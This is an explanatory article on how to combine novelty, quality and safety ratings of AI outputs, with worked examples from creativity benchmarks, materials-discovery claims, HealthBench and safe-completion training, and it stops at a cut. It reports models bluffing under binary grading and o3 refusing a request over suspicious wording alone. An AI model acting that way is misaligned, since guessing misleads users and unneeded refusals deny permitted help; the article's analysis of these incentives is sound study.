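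6. **Compare it with something trivial.** A judge should beat a rule that gives every design the middle mark, and one that prefers the longer text.
7. **Report both kinds of error.** For soundness, that means the share of bad designs it approves and the share of good ones it rejects. Work these out separately for familiar and unfamiliar designs, because a judge could look accurate overall while rejecting most of the unfamiliar ones that work.
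8. **Decide in advance what counts as passing.** She might let a judge score alone on a criterion only if it matches the experts about as often as they match each other, and if fewer than one verdict in ten changes with the wording. A judge that fails could still remove duplicates or flag gross errors for a person to check.
9. **Test again after any change.** A new version of the judge, a new prompt or a new system for generating designs can each undo the result. A fixed set of designs with expert marks makes the retest cheap, but she should add fresh designs each time so that nobody tunes the judge to the old ones.

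## Combining the ratings into one score

The clinic's engineer has four cooling designs and money for one prototype. Each design has a novelty rating and a reliability rating, both from 0 to 1. Design A, which resembles the roof panel, has 0.90 for novelty and 0.30 for reliability. Design C, which resembles the ice packs, has 0.30 for novelty and 0.95 for reliability. B (0.60, 0.70) and D (0.75, 0.50) fall in between. No design beats another on both criteria, so her choice depends on how she combines the ratings.

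The table works out four common formulas, with n for novelty and r for reliability.

| Design | Equal mean, (n + r) / 2 | 70% on novelty, 0.7n + 0.3r | Product, n × r | Harmonic mean, 2nr / (n + r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.30) | 1.20 / 2 = 0.600 | 0.630 + 0.090 = 0.720 | 0.270 | 0.54 / 1.20 = 0.450 |
| B (0.60, 0.70) | 1.30 / 2 = 0.650 | 0.420 + 0.210 = 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.84 / 1.30 = 0.646 |
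| C (0.30, 0.95) | 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 | 0.210 + 0.285 = 0.495 | 0.285 | 0.57 / 1.25 = 0.456 |
| D (0.75, 0.50) | 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 | 0.525 + 0.150 = 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.600 |
| Winner | B | A | B | B |

The engineer could instead set a gate, a minimum that a design must meet before its novelty counts. A gate at a reliability of 0.5 rejects A and leaves D as the most novel of the rest. A gate at 0.8 rejects every design except C. With the same ratings, every design therefore wins under at least one rule.

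### What each rule assumes

A weighted mean is w × n + (1 − w) × r, where n is novelty, r is reliability and w is the weight on novelty. The trade-off between the two criteria stays the same however high or low the ratings are. At w = 0.7, a gain of 0.03 in novelty always offsets a loss of 0.07 in reliability. The usual failure is that the top score goes to an output with a very high rating on one criterion and a very low rating on the other. At this weight, a design with perfect novelty and no chance of working would score 0.70, ahead of B, C and D.

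In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) score solutions to problems such as controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge. They define creativity as the equally weighted mean of novelty and utility, and report feasibility separately. A useless solution with full marks for novelty would get the same creativity score as one with half marks for both novelty and utility. That fits badly with the standard definition of creativity, which requires both.

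Choosing by weighted mean can also miss a good compromise. In the engineer's case, C wins when novelty has less than 45% of the weight, B wins between 45% and 57%, and A wins above that. D never wins alone because its ratings, and therefore its weighted mean, are exactly halfway between A's and B's, so at least one of them always scores as high or higher.

If n were the value of a design that works and r the chance that it works, n × r would be the design's expected value. Novelty isn't the same as value, so this only partly justifies multiplying the ratings. Using a product also means accepting that doubling one rating makes up for halving the other, and that nothing makes up for a zero. Each rating's weight becomes its exponent. With 70% of the weight on novelty, n^0.7 × r^0.3 gives D 0.664, A 0.647, B 0.628 and C 0.424, so D ranks first, whereas A ranks first in a mean with the same weights.

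Multiplying can also make a lead look bigger. In a study by Hu and colleagues, model teams scored about twice as high on creativity as human teams because the researchers multiplied novelty by usefulness. Averaging each group's mean novelty and usefulness ratings instead gives 0.558 for the models and 0.439 for the humans, a lead of 27%.

The harmonic mean assumes that an output's lower rating limits its value, and the score can never be more than twice that rating. Even with perfect novelty, A would reach only 0.46, well below D's 0.60. This rule fails when an output that is strong on only one criterion is still worth having. A design with 0.46 on both criteria would narrowly beat C, although the nurse would be better off with C.

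A gate followed by ranking on novelty gives each design a score of n if r is at least g, and rejects it otherwise. Using this rule means assuming that anything below g is unacceptable and that reliability above g has no further value. Because of the first assumption, a small difference in reliability near g can change the winner. D wins with a reliability of 0.50, but at 0.49 it would be rejected and B would win. Because of the second, D beats B even though D fails in half of cases and B fails in 30%. Which requirements should have a gate, and how strict it should be, depends on how serious a failure would be.

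The Pareto front compares outputs without computing a total score. It excludes an output only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The only assumption is that a higher rating on each criterion is better. All four designs are on the front because reliability rises each time novelty falls. If someone added a fifth design with ratings of 0.55 and 0.65, the engineer could drop it without choosing weights, since B beats it on both criteria.

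The Pareto front may not narrow the choice much. Among 100 outputs with no ties and unrelated ratings across criteria, about 5 would be on the front with two criteria, 14 with three and 59 with six. The most novel output is always on the front, even if it has no chance of working.

### When a high rating can make up for a low one

The rules differ most for a lopsided design such as A. The last column shows how much A's novelty could fall if its reliability rose by 0.01 and its score stayed the same. For small changes, the ratio of novelty lost to reliability gained is 1 under the equal mean, n/r under the product and (n/r)² under the harmonic mean.

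| Rule | Can high novelty make up for low reliability? | Novelty worth 0.01 of reliability, for A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | Yes, point for point | 0.01 |
| Product | Yes, in proportion, unless reliability is zero | About 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | Partly, and less as the gap widens | About 0.09 |
| Gate, then novelty | No below the gate, and above it there is nothing to make up for | No exchange rate |
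| Pareto front | The rule leaves this to the reader | No exchange rate |

### Where the scale starts

When ratings are multiplied, the ranking of outputs can depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, an output rated 9 for novelty and 2 for reliability beats one rated 4 for each, because 9 × 2 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16. If the scale runs from 0 to 9 instead, the same judgments give ratings that are each 1 lower, and the first output loses because 8 × 1 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9.

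The equal mean doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 1 from every mark lowers every mean by 1. But the same subtraction can change which output has the higher harmonic mean. On the 1–10 scale, (10, 3) has a higher harmonic mean than (5, 4), 4.62 to 4.44, but after the subtraction it has a lower one, 3.27 to 3.43.

Multiplying ratings only makes sense if zero means "none". On the original scale, where the lowest mark is 1, an output rated 10 for novelty and 1 for reliability scores 10 and beats an output rated 3 for both, which scores 9. Hu and colleagues moved the lowest mark to zero before multiplying, so the first output would score 0.

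Moving the lowest rating *in the batch* to zero is a mistake. Among the four designs, A would get zero for reliability and C would get zero for novelty, so both products would be zero, even though C works 95% of the time. When nobody knows what the lowest mark means, the engineer should try two plausible starting points and see whether the winner changes.

### Why a stated weight can mislead

A criterion can only affect the ranking if its ratings differ between outputs. Suppose a language model puts the four designs in the right order of reliability but squeezes its ratings together, giving A 0.60, D 0.63, B 0.66 and C 0.70. The engineer cares mostly about reliability, so she gives it 80% of the weight:

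- A: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.660
- D: 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.654
- B: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.648
- C: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.620

The least reliable design wins because a criterion's influence in a weighted mean is roughly its weight times the standard deviation of its ratings. That comes to 0.8 × 0.037 = 0.030 for reliability and 0.2 × 0.222 = 0.044 for novelty, so novelty has about one and a half times the influence of reliability with a quarter of the weight. In a product, influence depends on the spread in percentage terms. Language-model judges often give ratings with a narrow spread, like the reliability ratings here. Schopf and Färber's judges, for example, gave mostly 3s and 4s.

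Dividing each set of ratings by its standard deviation before applying the weights would make C the winner. This is right only if the judge's reliability ratings were too close together. If the four designs really were almost equally reliable, reliability should have little effect, and dividing would turn trivial differences into large ones. To check, the engineer can compare the range of the judge's reliability ratings with the range that experts used for the same designs.

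Noise causes the opposite problem. When raters disagree a lot and only two or three of them rate each design, the average ratings vary more by chance, and this extra variation gives the criterion more influence on the combined score.

### A gate on relevance

In January 2026, Nakajima and colleagues introduced the conditional divergent association task, the version of their word test with a cue word, and gave it a gate. A program compares meanings by cosine similarity and scores the first seven valid nouns in each list of ten:

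novelty = 100 × (1 − average similarity between the nouns)

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + average similarity between each noun and the cue)

A model passes the gate if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of nouns drawn at random (p < 0.001). Its final score is then its average novelty, and any further appropriateness does not raise that score.

The gate removed the random lists, but all fifteen models passed it at every temperature the researchers tested, so novelty alone determined their order. The small, fast models generally ranked first, and the larger ones got no credit for their more fitting words.

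The gate was very lenient. With roughly 500 lists on each side, a model could pass with an average only about 0.2 standard deviations above random. At a temperature of 1, the model closest to random, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 2.5 standard deviations above it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the small models, and the small models with the highest novelty were also the least appropriate, so a stricter gate would probably remove high-ranking models first.

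The gate applies to a model's average, so a model can pass even if some of its lists are irrelevant, and those lists may raise its novelty score. Someone choosing individual outputs should apply the gate to each one.

Summarizing the same ratings differently changes the result. Nakajima and colleagues drew a line between the random lists and a set of obvious associations, and measured how far the models on the Pareto front were above it. By that measure, the large models did slightly better. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the rankings are more useful for understanding the scoring rules than for judging current systems.

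Part of the trade-off comes from the measures. Nouns that are all close to the cue must be fairly close to each other. If seven nouns have an average similarity of c to the cue, their average similarity to each other is at least (7c² − 1) / 6. At c = 0.7, novelty can't be higher than about 60 for any model.

### A rising cutoff for factual accuracy

CREATE, a benchmark released by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues in March 2026, shows what happens to a ranking as a gate gets stricter. Each of its 931 questions asks for as many chains of facts as possible connecting two things. One asks for links between the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and any member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One chain runs through the University of California, Los Angeles, where Abdul-Jabbar studied and the mathematician Terence Tao, a member, works.

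A language model marks each fact in a chain from 1 to 5 for how specific it is. A relation that at most ten people or things could share gets a 5, and one that 5,000 or more could share gets a 1. The chain's mark q is that of its weakest fact. The total, which Wadhwa and colleagues call creative utility, adds up the chains in an order that favours good and different ones:

utility = q₁ + 0.9 × q₂ × d₂ + 0.9² × q₃ × d₃ + …

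Here d is a chain's distance in meaning from the nearest chain already counted. It ranges from 0 for a copy to 1 for a completely different chain. A first chain with a mark of 4 adds 4 to the score. A second chain with a mark of 3 and d = 0.5 adds 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35.

The starting point of the scale also affects the total. Because the lowest mark is 1, ten completely different chains of the weakest kind add up to 6.5, while a single chain of the strongest kind scores 5. If the scale started at 0, the ten weak chains would add up to 0.

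Wadhwa and colleagues then recalculated utility while raising the share of facts in a chain that had to be true. The table shows the two extremes.

| Model | Share of facts judged true | Utility, no cutoff | Utility, only fully true chains | Share of utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 18.70 | 10.41 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 17.87 | 9.39 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 15.40 | 12.03 | 78% |
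| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 14.24 | 8.54 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 13.15 | 5.11 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 9.98 | 5.30 | 53% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0.72 | 9.55 | 5.52 | 58% |

GPT-5 rises from third to first, and Qwen3-32B falls from fifth to last. Such a reversal doesn't always happen. In a later version of the paper with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest utility without a cutoff and, along with GPT-5.5, did best when only fully true chains counted.

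A cutoff on whole chains rejects many more chains than the share of true facts suggests. If errors were independent, a model that got 87% of its facts right would get 66% of three-fact chains entirely right, and a model that got 61% right would get only 23%. Utility fell in steps as the cutoff rose, with the steepest drop between 0.5 and 0.7. Many chains have only two or three facts, so raising the cutoff through that range removes every three-fact chain with one error at once.

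The gate also depends on the judge that checks the facts. On 346 facts that the researchers had labelled, the judge caught 94% of the false ones but rejected 23% of the true ones. At that rate, again assuming independent errors, a chain of three true facts would pass only 46% of the time. Many of the mistakes involved obscure people and things. A strict cutoff may therefore remove some of the most original true chains, which are the ones a creativity benchmark should reward.

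Still, the formula gave more consistent results than a single overall rating. Wadhwa and colleagues had three language models judge the outputs of six others, and the formula ranked the six in the same order with every judge. Agreement between the judges was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the judges rated creativity from 1 to 5 instead, agreement was 0.31, and GPT-5, which came first under the formula, ranked anywhere from third to fifth.

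### The harmonic mean of originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, scored stories, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems by the harmonic mean of originality and quality. Originality is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that don't appear in the model's training text. They could measure it only for models with public training data, so they used the small and now old Pythia and OLMo families. GPT-4o marked quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers moved the lowest mark to zero.

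The table gives averages for poetry, using runs of six words. The human lines appear twice because their originality depends on which training text the researchers compared them with.

| Source of the lines | Originality | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, against Pythia's training text | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.496 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.705 | 0.444 | 0.459 |
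| Human, against OLMo's training text | 0.462 | 0.626 | 0.439 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.866 | 0.617 | 0.665 |

Every model in the table scores higher than the human lines on originality alone. When quality is included in the combined score, the human lines rank above both Pythia models, whose quality is much lower. OLMo-7B-Instruct, which had further training to follow instructions, still ranks above the human lines because its quality almost matches theirs.

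The size of the human lead over Pythia is doubtful. An average of harmonic means can't be higher than the harmonic mean of the averages. For the human lines, that limit is 2 × 0.520 × 0.626 / 1.146 = 0.568, but the published figure is 0.588, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or covers a different set of lines. If the originality and quality figures are right, the lead over Pythia-6.9B is at most 0.109, compared with the published 0.129.

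The length of the word runs used to measure originality affects how much originality counts relative to quality in the combined score. When OLMo-7B-Instruct completed stories, its combined score was 0.058 above the human level with runs of four words, 0.044 above with five and 0.007 below with six. Its quality was 0.852 throughout, but its originality rose from 0.171 with four-word runs to 0.680 with six, since long runs are more likely to be new. Under a harmonic mean, the effect of a small gain in originality, relative to the same gain in quality, is the square of quality divided by originality. At these averages, a small gain in originality raised the combined score about 25 times as much as the same gain in quality with four-word runs, and only 1.6 times as much with six.

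Combining the scores also changed which temperature looked best. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 for the basic OLMo-7B model, originality kept rising, so the highest setting would look best on originality alone. The combined score rose at first and then fell as quality got worse, and the best setting differed between tasks.

### When to publish separate scores

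The engineer needs a single winner because she can build only one prototype, and she can decide for herself how much reliability to give up for novelty. Someone who publishes ratings for other people can't make that decision for them.

Separate scores are the better choice in at least these cases:

- **Readers will use the outputs differently.** Anyone can apply their own weights to two published ratings, but nobody can recover two ratings from one total.
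- **The winner depends on a choice that is hard to defend.** B wins under the equal mean, but loses if novelty's weight falls below 45% or rises above 57%.
- **One rating is much less trustworthy than the others.** A total hides which part of a lead comes from noise.
- **One criterion is safety.** A reader should be able to see a low safety rating even when everything else about the output is excellent.

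*NoveltyBench*, a test in which a model gives ten answers to each prompt, scores novelty and quality separately. Using those scores, *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) reported that extra training made a small Llama model's answers more varied with no significant change in quality. A higher combined score alone would not have shown whether quality had suffered.

A program that must choose outputs without human help needs a single score, although optimising a model for that score also has effects. When a single score is used, it's worth publishing the separate ratings too. Nakajima and colleagues recommend reporting how many models pass the gate, the final score with its margin of error, and each model's average on both criteria next to simple baselines such as random words.

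The ratings of individual outputs should be available too. Averages aren't enough to test another formula, because combining averages can give a different result from averaging combined scores. For Pythia-6.9B's poetry, the harmonic mean of the two averages is 0.545, while the average of the harmonic means for individual lines is 0.459.

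## Setting limits for reliability and safety

With a gate at a reliability of 0.5, D won among the engineer's four cooling designs. With a gate at 0.8, only C passed. To choose between the two gates, she needs to know what happens when a design fails and who is relying on it at the time.

### When to exclude an output and when to mark it down

Suppose the roof panel fails on one night in ten. That should lower its rank if the box holds bottles of water and a thermometer, because a failure wastes a night of the engineer's work. If the box holds a district's only vaccine, the same failure rate should exclude the panel, because a failure could leave children unprotected without anyone noticing.

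The right treatment depends on how severe the worst realistic failure would be, whether it is reversible, and whether someone will test the output before anyone relies on it.

| Output | Worst realistic failure | Reversible? | Tested before use? | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a new cooling box | Wasted time and money | Mostly | Yes | Lower rank |
| Program that reorders the clinic's supplies | Lost stock records | Yes, from a backup | Yes | Lower rank |
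| Advice to a parent about a child's fever | Death | No | No | Exclusion |
| Instructions for making a virus spread more easily | An epidemic | No | The test is itself dangerous | Exclusion |

A research proposal with a one-in-ten chance of success can go ahead if the test is safe, but medical advice with the same odds shouldn't be given, because the patient would be the first person to try it.

If an output brings a gain G when it works and a loss L when it fails, using it gives a net gain on average when its chance of working is above L / (G + L). This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, a 99.5% chance of working gives an average gain of 0.5, while a 98% chance gives an average loss of 1. Nobody can tell 98% from 99.5% by reading a design, so a gate that requires strong evidence is safer than this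 calculation. Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm, since later successes can't make up for a death.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards models for bluffing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

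They propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what answering is worth to a model that is 80% confident.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence |
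|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 |

The paper lists the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. At a threshold of 0.9, the model does better by abstaining.

The penalty for an error is measured in correct answers, so an engineer can calculate the confidence threshold from the harm an error would do. If wrong advice about a vaccine does 19 times as much harm as right advice does good, the threshold should be 19/20, or 0.95. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the question states them. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a clinic knows how its answers will be used and can base its penalties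 on the harm that errors would do. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their rule treats all errors alike, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose.

An explicit threshold also makes the model's behaviour easy to audit. The engineer can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that, at each one, the answers the model gives are right at least as often as the threshold requires.

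### Speculative ideas with a label

Suppose the roof panel has a 20% chance of working. Proposing it has an expected score of −0.6 at a threshold of 0.5 and −7.0 at 0.9, so a model that maximises its expected score will not propose it. A nurse needs that caution during a power cut, but an engineer choosing prototypes would lose the kind of output she most wanted.

One problem is that the rule gives 1 point for every correct answer, whether familiar or new. If a new design that works earns V points instead, proposing it has a positive expected score when p, its probability of working, is above penalty / (V + penalty). With V at 5 and a penalty of 1, the cutoff is 17%, and the roof panel qualifies. With a penalty of 9, the cutoff rises to 64%. Extra credit for novelty can therefore justify proposing a design that is unlikely to work, but only when the penalty for errors is small.

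Labeling an idea as untested also changes what the model has claimed. If the panel fails, "This panel will keep the vaccine cold" is false, but "Nobody has tested this, and it has about a one-in-five chance of working" may still be true. Kalai and colleagues note that hedging falls outside their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know", and they don't offer a rule for scoring it.

The engineer could instead score the stated probability, using the same squared error as for a judge's forecasts. A model whose probabilities are far off then loses points even if some of its ideas succeed. She also has to stop the model from avoiding every penalty by calling everything speculative. She could do this by applying the ordinary penalty to factual claims within an idea labelled speculative, such as the lining's melting point.

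The label is enough protection only if the reader will test the idea. A nurse in a hurry may skip over "about a one-in-five chance", or pass the design to a colleague without the label. A system that gives people advice to act on should leave such ideas out, even when the labels are accurate.

### Why a safety check works worst on novel outputs

People design safety checks around failures they have already seen, and language-model judges often approve unsound proposals too readily. Novel outputs may therefore be harder to check, as well as more often unsafe.

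Suppose 5% of familiar outputs and 15% of novel outputs are unsafe. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the unsafe familiar outputs and 60% of the unsafe novel ones, and passes 90% of the safe outputs in both groups. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs of each kind.

| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 50 | 150 |
| Unsafe outputs that pass | 5 | 60 |
| Safe outputs that pass | 855 | 765 |
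| Share of passed outputs that are unsafe | 5 / 860 = 0.6% | 60 / 825 = 7.3% |

These invented rates show how two moderate differences combine into a large one. If the check caught 90% of unsafe outputs in both groups, only 1.9% of the novel outputs that passed would be unsafe. To lower that share to 0.6%, the check would have to catch 97% of the unsafe novel outputs.

An overall figure would hide the higher risk of novel outputs. If one output in ten is novel, about 1.2% of everything that passes is unsafe, which may look acceptable, but the novel tenth accounts for more than half of those unsafe outputs. A rule that picks the most novel output that passes the gate will almost always choose from this riskier group. The engineer should require stronger evidence for novel designs if separate error rates show that the check catches fewer of their faults.

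### How many trials are enough

Testing can replace the raters' guesses, but a short run of successes doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A design with failure rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without failing. A panel that fails one night in ten has a 4% chance of getting through 30 nights without failing. So after 30 nights without a failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 9.5%.

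This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the panel fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 nights without a failure, and showing less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tests also have to cover the conditions in which the panel will be used. If humidity stops the lining from refreezing, 300 nights in the dry season don't show how often the panel will fail in the rainy season.

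Health workers have already run these trials for ice packs, so a new design needs far more additional testing to show that it meets the same limit. The engineer may find it cheaper to make failures less serious. An indicator on each vial that changes colour when the vaccine has been too warm wouldn't make the panel more reliable, but the nurse could throw away the spoiled vials, and the worst result would be a costly loss of vaccine rather than a child left unprotected.

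### A scheme made entirely of gates

Researchers who use AI to design crystals usually report the share of a model's outputs that are stable, unique and novel, or SUN. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, used this measure for MatterGen, a Microsoft model. Each crystal must pass three gates:

- **Stable:** its calculated energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the "convex hull", the lowest energy that a combination of materials in the reference set could reach with the same mix of elements.
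- **Unique:** it matches no other crystal from the same model.
- **New:** it matches nothing in a reference set of about 970,000 structures, some of them real and many only computed.

The final score is the product of three test results, each 0 or 1, so a crystal that fails any test scores 0. Stability here is a rough guide to whether a laboratory could make the crystal. The score includes no test for safety, and a stable crystal can be poisonous.

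The share of generated materials that count as stable depends heavily on the stability limit. Of 1,024 crystals generated by MatterGen, 75% had energies within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull, which is calculated from a set of reference materials, but only 3% were below the hull. When the hull was calculated from a smaller reference set, 13% were below it. A success rate therefore means little unless the limit and the reference set are reported with it.

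Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, object to the hard cutoff of 0.1 eV. It gives a crystal at 0.11 eV the same score as one at 1.0 eV, and about 20% of the crystals in the Materials Project database that chemists have already made are above it. The researchers warn that a strict limit may leave only the least novel candidates.

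Their alternative lowers the stability score gradually, from 1 on the hull to 0 at about 0.43 eV above it. A crystal at 0.09 eV gets 0.79, one at 0.11 gets 0.74, and one at 1.0 gets 0. It also scores uniqueness and novelty by degree. A test set of known crystals clearly outscored all seven generative models they compared under the hard gates, but MatterGen and another model, Chemeleon2, beat the test set under the gradual version.

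That reversal doesn't show that the models improved on known materials. Negishi and colleagues acknowledge that a permissive limit credits more crystals that nobody can make, and that whether a model beats the test set depends on how strongly the formula penalises instability. They recommend the gradual mark for early screening, followed by better calculations and experiments.

They also found that the usual uniqueness test can depend on the order in which a program compares the crystals. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. In the order A, B, C, only one of the three counts as unique, while in the order A, C, B, two do. This has little effect in practice, since shuffling 10,000 crystals moved the score only between 0.9940 and 0.9947.

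The novelty gate has more serious faults. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) describes a MatterGen crystal that matched nothing in the training set but was a training structure with one nickel atom removed. Another was two training structures stacked together. The 2023 preprint *MatterGen* reports a crystal that passed the novelty filter although its structure was in the training data. The program had compared the crystal with the training data before letting its atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions.

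None of the three gates tests whether a material would be useful. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, but according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that its candidates were all three of novel, credible and useful. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) recommends reporting the separate rates for stable, unique and novel crystals alongside the total, which would at least show which gate excluded the most candidates.

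### Whether the new materials were new

In 2023, a team at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new materials from 58 predicted targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new.

Much of the dispute is about disorder. Calculations usually give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real samples two elements often share positions at random. A program can classify the ordered version as a new material when chemists have long known the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They argue that anyone who claims a new material should explain how it differs from known ones and check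 whether known materials could explain the measurements.

In *Author Correction*, the Berkeley team of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the data by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. That is a much weaker claim than the one most readers took from the original paper. The two sides still count successes differently, because the corrected total includes partly disordered versions of a target.

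A similar problem arose when Zeni and colleagues made one of MatterGen's designs, a tantalum chromium oxide, and reported a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was essentially a compound first reported in 1971, and that MatterGen's reference set included it. When he refitted the published measurements, the ratio of tantalum to chromium was closer to the known compound's than to the design's.

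He admits that his figure for the composition may also be wrong, because the original paper doesn't describe the instrument. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so the verdict depends partly on whether a new ratio of the same elements counts as a new material. Apart from some disordered iron oxides, he found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions. One bad example can't show how often the novelty gate fails, though this was the material that Zeni and colleagues had chosen to synthesize.

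In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted elements together in an electric arc to try to make 34 compounds that public databases placed on or near the hull. Only three were previously unreported compounds that formed an ordered structure some database had predicted. Ten formed disordered versions. Three others were compounds that chemists had already reported, but the team found those reports only in a more thorough literature search afterwards.

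Three in 34 is a low yield for candidates that had passed a stability gate, although the predictions came from databases rather than a generative model, and a compound that doesn't form in an arc furnace might form by another method. Di Gianluca and colleagues contrast this result with a study by Gautier and colleagues, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Those 16 all came from a single chemical family, which Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest chemists already understood well. The contrast is consistent with a gate working best on outputs close to familiar ones, but it isn't proof, because the two studies also calculated stability differently.

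A second easy check would have saved some of the work. The researchers had a model that predicts from the formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. All six targets that formed a predicted ordered structure, including known compounds, had a predicted disorder risk of 20% or less. Many other low-risk targets failed, so passing this check is a reason to try a compound but not to expect success.

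### Medical rubrics that subtract points

HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians, uses penalties instead of gates. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. The benchmark averages these scores across conversations and raises a negative average to zero.

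Suppose a nurse asks what to do with vaccine after a power cut, and the criteria are as follows:

- +10 for telling her not to use the vaccine until someone has checked its temperature record
- +7 for explaining how to read the thermometer's log
- +5 for saying whom to call
- −10 for telling her that frozen vaccine is safe once it thaws

A thorough answer that meets all four criteria scores (22 − 10) / 22 = 0.55. A short answer that meets only the first scores 10 / 22 = 0.45. The thorough answer scores higher despite its dangerous advice because its other merits outweigh the penalty, which is already the largest allowed.

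Averaging dilutes the penalty further. If 99 answers score 0.60 each and one answer containing only the dangerous advice scores −0.45, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.59, a difference most readers would ignore.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) makes the same criticism of averages. It reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably. Those models are now old, but an average can hide such failures in any model.

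Negative points work well for faults that should lower an answer's score without ruling it out, such as needless jargon. For advice that could kill someone, a gate that sets the score to zero is better. The benchmark could apply this gate to any answer that meets a criterion worth, say, −8 points or less, and report separately how often that happens. The language model that grades the answers will sometimes wrongly flag an answer as dangerous, so a physician should check answers before they get a zero.

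### Scoring helpfulness and safety together

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and train the model to maximise

reward = h × s

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline case. Helpfulness includes suggesting safe alternatives and explaining a refusal, so a model can earn a good score without doing what the user asked.

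The method scores the answer instead of guessing the user's intentions. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse requests that looked malicious, answered one question about igniting fireworks remotely but refused another that asked for the same details in more suspicious words, even though any danger in answering would come from those details.

Because the rule multiplies the two scores, it blocks an answer only when the safety score is exactly zero. Suppose a full answer that is a borderline violation gets 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, while a careful partial answer gets 0.5 and 1.0. The full answer scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. The rule therefore protects against serious harm only if the grader gives a zero for safety to every answer that could cause it.

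Safe-completion training worked well in OpenAI's tests. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

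There are several reasons for caution about these results:

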